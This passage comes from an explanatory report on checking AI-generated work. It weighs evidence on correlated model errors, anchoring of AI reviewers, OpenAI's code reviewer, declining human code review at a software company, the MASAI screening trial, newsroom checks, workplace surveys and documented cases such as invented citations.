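The researchers then used messages from a company's compliance system that people had already labelled. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an older AI system had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it wasn't shown the older system's label, but only 11.3% when it was. In a separate set of messages, showing it a false label made it change 17 of 167 correct verdicts to match.

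These tests measure the harm from misleading verdicts, because the earlier scores were random and the earlier labels were all wrong. In real work, an earlier verdict is often right, and a reviewer that takes it into account may be more accurate overall. But a manager who wants a second opinion shouldn't count that reviewer's verdict as independent of the earlier one.

A warning to ignore the earlier verdict worked in one test and failed in another. With the warning, GPT-4.1 judged the compliance messages as accurately with the false label as without it. When it scored a summary from 0 to 5, the warning didn't help, and asking it to reason step by step made the earlier verdict's effect worse. It's simpler to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt.

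### When two models make the same mistake

Two AI systems may miss the same errors even if neither sees the other's verdict. Suppose both check the same 100 faulty drafts and each misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second system misses 20% of the 20 drafts that the first missed, so four go undetected. If both systems miss the same drafts, all 20 go undetected despite the second check.

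Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each system misses a share m of faulty drafts and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each check misses 20% of errors (m) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.39, both checks miss 10.2% of errors. The second check therefore roughly halves the number of errors that get through, whereas an independent one would cut it to a fifth.

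The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Using different developers barely helped, since models from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than models from different families. Some items were ambiguous, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so a few of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

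Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If a manager had accepted the unanimous verdicts and sent the other items to people, the reviewers would have seen about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items.

Other measurements also find that models share errors:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.
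- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

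Better models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

The same overlap matters when one model writes the work and another reviews it. If both misread a rule in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A manager who estimates the error rate from an AI reviewer's verdicts could therefore underestimate it and check too little of the work. She needs people to audit some of the items the AI reviewer approved.

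### Whether the second reviewer should be a different model

Multiple-choice tests don't show how many errors a second reviewer would find in a real document. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 64 of the errors between them. One review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85.

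This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. It found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Opus reviews together. The mixed pair did only slightly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and the difference could have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, found fewer errors than Opus did, so being a different model wasn't enough on its own.

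Of the 150 errors, 65 were missed by both Opus and GPT-5.4. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3, not far from Kohli's figure, although the task was very different.

These counts are uncertain, partly because a program decided which findings matched the planted errors and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The three Opus runs also found very different numbers of errors (56, 37 and 29), and the main comparison used the best run. Song acknowledges that none of the Opus review records can be checked against the model's original output, because only the other models' raw output was kept.

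The advisory firm could measure how often two AI checkers miss the same errors in its own work by giving both the same 50 summaries with known errors. If each checker missed ten and their misses were independent, both would miss about two of the same summaries. If both missed eight of the same summaries, the second checker would catch only two of the ten that the first missed. The firm would then probably do better to replace the second checker with a different kind of check, such as a program that compares each balance with the account record.

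## Records from organisations, surveys and case reports

Some companies use AI reviewers every day, and a few have published records of the results. Unlike most of the experiments, these records come from real work done under deadlines, but they rarely include errors that went undetected.

### OpenAI's rule for reporting a bug

An AI reviewer reads every code change that OpenAI's staff propose. When it suspects a bug, it can either leave a comment or let the change pass. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they want it to make the comments that maximise

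(chance the finding is right × cost saved) − cost of checking the finding − (chance it's wrong × cost of a false alarm)

A manager can use the break-even rule to decide whether to have an item checked. OpenAI's formula applies once the reviewer has checked the item and found something suspicious, so it sets the criterion, in signal detection terms.

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 120 minutes later, that a programmer needs 5 minutes to look into a comment, and that a false alarm does the equivalent of another 10 minutes of damage by making people trust the tool less. The reviewer should report any bug that has more than about a 12% chance of being real (15/130). If fixing the bug saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75% (15/20). A typo that would waste two minutes isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain of it, because looking into the comment takes longer than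 that. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in someone's private research notes.

They give no values for these costs and call their balance "an opinionated guess". They put precision (the share of comments that are right) ahead of recall (their term for the detection rate) because programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. The reviewer therefore misses somewhat more bugs than it has to. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it makes the opposite choice and accepts many false alarms from its automatic checks, since no programmer has to read them.

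The advisory firm should do its own calculation before copying the precision-first setting. If it takes 12 minutes to look into a flagged client summary, and catching a real error saves 280 minutes, an AI checker should flag any summary with more than a 4.3% chance of being wrong. Many of those flags would be false alarms, which is acceptable only if staff keep reading them carefully, and OpenAI doubts that programmers would.

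Authors edit their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to an edit, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. The comments on AI-written code may be worse, or people may be less willing to alter code they didn't write. By October 2025 the reviewer was also reading more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

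These are the company's own figures about its product, and none of them measures escaped errors. If the reviewer leaves 80 comments on 1,000 code changes and the authors act on 42 of the comments, the share acted on is about 53%, whether the changes contained 50 bugs or 500. An author may also act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

A high share isn't always good either. If authors act on nearly every comment, the reviewer is probably leaving out some worth making. With the invented costs above, a comment is worth making if it has at least a 12% chance of being right.

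Trębacz and colleagues tested the detection rate by giving the reviewer different amounts of computing time and counting how many known bugs it found. The reviewer found a large share even with little time, though with less time its performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed. The team also reports that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, but it gives no figure, and better code from newer models could also have caused the drop.

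### A software company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of code changes accepted per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

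It reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is an increase of 1.46 times.

The total number of code changes rose further, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

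| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company later handled 310 changes for every 100 it had handled before. At these shares, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but later approved twice as many without commenting.

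The queue model predicts roughly this for busy reviewers, but it can't explain the whole result, because late in the period the company deliberately let some changes through with only an AI review. The company measured success by accepted changes per engineer, which showed only the increase in output.

Any damage to quality didn't show up in the company's records. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, after He and colleagues adjusted for developers being busier in general. He and colleagues describe the acceptance rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes not accepted rose from 9% to 15%.

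The steady reversal rate has at least three possible explanations. Human reviews may never have caught many serious bugs, or the AI reviewer may have caught the ones people no longer did. The bugs may also still be in the code, because a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and they claim only that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

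Even at a constant error rate, many more errors would escape at this volume. If 2% of changes contained an escaped error both before and after, the company would go from two such errors to more than six for every 100 changes it used to handle. To find out which explanation is right, it could have someone blind-audit random samples of changes that a person had commented on, changes that a person had approved without comment, and changes that only the AI had reviewed. It would need to compare changes of similar difficulty, because it may well have sent the riskier ones to people.

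Reviewers don't seem to skip a change simply because AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The review rate in these organisations stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it.

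In one such group, which the paper calls fleet operators, humans reviewed fewer than 30% of changes by the end of the study period. The typical figure was 40% in projects that were active throughout. But only about half of the fleet operators' changes were reviewed in early 2024, before AI agents could have written them, so part of the difference predates AI agents.

How carefully a change is reviewed may also have little to do with its risk. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. Projects approved such changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people who didn't own the code than when they came from core members. A manager trying to minimise expected loss would usually review the non-owners' changes more carefully, unless they were working on much safer tasks.

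### A randomised test of when to add a second reader

Neither company's records can show what would have happened under a different review rule. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, allows that comparison because it randomly assigned women to one of two rules. Under the standard rule, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

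This is a real test of a threshold for human reading, although the radiologists checked X-ray images rather than AI-written work. Cancer was as rare as it is in ordinary screening, whereas errors in most experiments on AI output are more common than in ordinary work.

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard rule, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. False positives didn't rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

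Cutting two readings per mammogram by 44% leaves an average of 1.12, so about one woman in eight had a second reader. The software therefore picked out a small group that deserved more attention, which is what the advisory firm's manager needs.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. These are close to escaped errors: some will have grown since the last screening, but the readers missed others. The group screened with the software had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference could have been chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the new rule wasn't worse. It is much better evidence than a steady reversal rate for code.

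*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the threshold. Removing a second reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detections probably came from that support, or from radiologists looking more closely at mammograms with a score of 10. A manager who copied the threshold without the support might save the time but find fewer errors than before.

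Every mammogram in MASAI also had at least one human reader. The trial therefore supports giving low-risk items one reader instead of two, which is a smaller step than giving them none.

The threshold's effect also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the update would roughly halve the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist, from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave a score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of these cancers, which were the hardest to catch, would still have had only one reader.

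### Newsrooms where a person checks every story

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each, and a second model checks those suggestions. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) reports that the second model rejected about one in six attempts in October across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist checks whatever is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

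The second model may reject good suggestions and pass bad ones, so one in six isn't an error rate. The order does fit Zhong's model, in which a checker who rarely spoils good work should come last.

Nobody had measured how long the human check takes, so Trattner, who directs a media research centre in Bergen, asked about it. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner as VG, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and an AI system writes a short version of each. The paper's development editor estimates that checking the short version takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes.

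If an editor would spend the same time on either version, the newspaper saves about 15 to 100 minutes of reporters' time a day. That isn't much, but the check clearly takes less time than the writing it replaces. The editor guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and says the newspaper has never, as far as it knows, published a critical mistake this way. All these figures are one person's estimates. Trattner also declares that the newspaper and its owner help fund his centre.

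The check is quick because the reporter has just written the story and already knows what the summary should contain. In the search model, this shortens the average time to find an error. The advisory firm could try this by giving each summary to the adviser who was at the meeting. If that adviser needs two minutes instead of 12 and still catches 80% of errors, the review threshold falls from 5.4% to 0.9%. The average total per summary falls from 15 minutes without a check to 5.8 minutes with one, and checking all 500 summaries takes under 17 hours a week.

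The 80% figure is doubtful. An adviser will remember what worried the client, which is hard for software to check, but may not remember the exact balance. Software can check the balance easily, so the firm would probably want both kinds of check.

Business advice often recommends the opposite. The website Under30CEO and Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* both tell readers to have someone else check a draft, because whoever generated it already believes it. The two approaches are compatible if the checker knows the source material but has no stake in the draft. A reporter who wrote the original story is in that position, but an employee who asked an AI system to research an unfamiliar market isn't. Neither outlet reports testing its advice, and the newspaper hasn't tested its practice either.

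### What people can report in a survey

Surveys cover far more organisations than these records do. But respondents can report only what they have seen, so surveys are more useful for estimating some numbers in the break-even rule than others.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, which the company ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025. Of these workers, 40% had received workslop (poor AI-generated work) in the past month. Respondents said each case took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. People should have a fair idea of how much time they lost to someone else's bad work, so a manager with no better figure could use this average as a rough estimate of the time lost to each poor internal document.

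The survey is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Recipients have to guess whether AI wrote something, and they can't report a mistake that fooled them. The researchers' definition, which Fortune (2025) quotes, covers only work that lacks substance, so a useful report with one wrong figure might not count. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* adds that respondents judged 15.4% of the content they received to be workslop. That is probably the average among the 40% who had received any, which makes it about 6% overall. For it to be the average over everyone, those 40% would have to have judged more than a third of the content they received to be workslop.

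BetterUp sells a platform that it says improves the way staff work with AI, so it benefits when workslop looks expensive. It estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 comes to $22 million a year. A manager who multiplied $186 by her whole staff would therefore overestimate the cost by a factor of two and a half.

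Some survey questions ask respondents to compare what happened with something they couldn't observe. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday in which 3,200 employees reported that rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved them. To answer accurately, they would need to know how long each task would have taken without AI.

#### How much work firms check

In a survey published in March 2025, McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, asked companies how much of their AI output people review. According to AI Native Landscape, 27% said they review all of it before use, and a similar share said they review 20% or less. Respondents can describe the official policy, and perhaps the practice in their own department, but few people in a large company could know how much is reviewed across the whole company.

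They may also differ on what counts as a review. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a manager could have truthfully said in 2026 that people reviewed 68% of code changes or that they reviewed 21%.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey's newer survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that the companies McKinsey classes as high performers build human checks into their AI processes more often than other companies do. They also redesign their workflows about three times as often and spend a larger share of their technology budget on AI, so the survey can't show that the checks made them successful.

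In a 2026 study for the design software company Figma, YouGov asked more directly about unchecked work. Dynamic Business reports that the study covered more than 1,000 Australian professionals and 200 senior decision-makers at organisations that use generative AI. Among the professionals, 27% said that where they work, customers and people inside the organisation receive AI output that nobody has checked. Among the decision-makers, 28% said the same. Figma has an interest in the results, since its Australian manager used them to argue for human craft in design.

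Respondents know whether they check their own work, but they have to guess whether their colleagues do. The question also doesn't distinguish a firm that sends out one unchecked birthday message from one that sends out unchecked contracts. Under the break-even rule, leaving an item unchecked isn't necessarily a mistake.

People may also overestimate their own care. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), describes a spring 2026 poll of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 77% said they check AI-assisted work more closely than work done entirely by people. The software company's records show silent approvals doubling. Both could be true, since these are different people in different jobs, but a manager who wants to know how carefully her staff review should look at records of their reviews before asking them. In the same poll, 57%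 of managers said they had corrected or redone work by a colleague who relied too much on AI. That answer deserves more trust because the managers did the correcting themselves.

#### Whether errors reached a client

Survey respondents know least about the errors that get past review, because usually nobody noticed them. Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error* (2026) announces a poll of people in finance who use the company's software. Macabacus sells tools for checking financial documents, so it benefits from a high figure. Under30CEO points this out and adds that respondents reported what they believe happened rather than what an audit confirmed.

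As Under30CEO describes it, the finding covers errors that reached either a client or a senior colleague who was making a decision, although the headline mentions only clients. The errors that reached a colleague may have gone no further. The number of respondents is also unclear. The press release refers to a survey of the company's 75,000 users but doesn't give the number who answered, and Under30CEO treats all 75,000 as respondents, which would be an extraordinary response rate.

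Even if every respondent was right, a manager couldn't work out the error rate from the 62%, because that figure also depends on how much work each person handles. Suppose everyone handles the same number of AI-assisted documents a year and errors are independent. If each person handles 20, then 62% of people will see at least one escaped error when 4.7% of documents contain one. If each person handles 100, a rate of 1% is enough, and if each handles 1,000, a rate of 0.1% is enough. A manager would make very different decisions at 4.7% and 0.1%.

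Survey questions about audit findings should produce better answers than questions about beliefs. In 2026 Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting, surveyed 2,272 professionals, including 847 senior executives, and 26% of the executives said that internal audits had found AI errors. Two articles disagree about when the audits found them. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* says the errors had already reached investors, boards or other outside audiences, while Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, says the audits caught them beforehand. A manager would need to see the wording of the question before using the figure, because the 26% could be executives who know of errors that got out or executives who know of errors that were caught in time.

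Many organisations couldn't answer such questions from their records anyway. In a report about finance departments, KPMG (2026) found that only 29% of organisations track where their adoption of AI fails. KPMG sells audits and assurance and recommends that companies prepare for more of both. Still, the finding would help to explain why so many surveys ask for impressions.

### Documented failures

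Case reports usually give much more detail about what went wrong than about who, if anyone, had checked the work. Without that information, a manager can't tell whether review failed or never happened.

Deloitte Australia's 2025 government report cited invented papers, though somebody at the firm presumably read it before it went out. Looking up a reference reveals almost every invented paper, so it's fairly safe to conclude that nobody looked these up, or that nobody acted on the result. The case is therefore evidence against relying on a general read-through, but not much evidence about how well checking the references properly would have worked. If the report had 150 references and each took two minutes to look up, the check would have taken five hours.

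In the case that Hobbs and Hinson reported in 2026, nobody reviewed the AI-drafted message about a lawyer's appeal. Their account is more believable than most because they describe their own mistake, but it also helps explain why someone might want their fact-checking tool.

TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that Business Insider removed two first-person essays by a supposed freelancer after learning in August 2025 that they appeared to be AI-written. Its editors may not have known that they had AI output to review, and a rule about how closely to check AI drafts does not help with drafts submitted under a person's name.

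Accounts of an older Norwegian case seem to disagree about whether anyone reviewed the AI's output. In September 2023, VG published an AI-written summary which said that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. He had only posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος writes that newsrooms responded by having a person check AI text before publication, which implies that nobody had done so before. But an employee of VG's owner told Trattner that keeping a person in the loop had always been a firm principle. If somebody did read the summary before publication, the case shows how easily a reviewer can miss even a startling error; otherwise, it shows only what an unchecked summary can contain.

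Cases are more useful for estimating the loss, L, because they show consequences that a manager might not have thought of. Deloitte lost part of a fee, had to correct the report and had to deal with the publicity. VG's sports editor had to apologise in public. A manager can estimate the loss from each of these consequences for her own work.

The total will probably overstate the loss from an ordinary error, since newspapers rarely report a wrong figure that a client corrected with one phone call. It's more useful for estimating rare, very large losses.

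Where the law or a professional code requires someone to check a document, that duty overrides any threshold, however rarely the documents are wrong.

These cases can't be used to estimate the error rate, p, because they don't include the total number of AI-assisted outputs. One bad report would be 10% of Deloitte Australia's AI-assisted reports if it had published ten that year, and 0.1% if it had published 1,000. VG's mistake is a little easier to put in proportion, since a paper that publishes 200 articles a day publishes 73,000 a year, but nobody knows how many of its 2023 articles had an AI summary, or how many of those summaries contained a less noticeable mistake.
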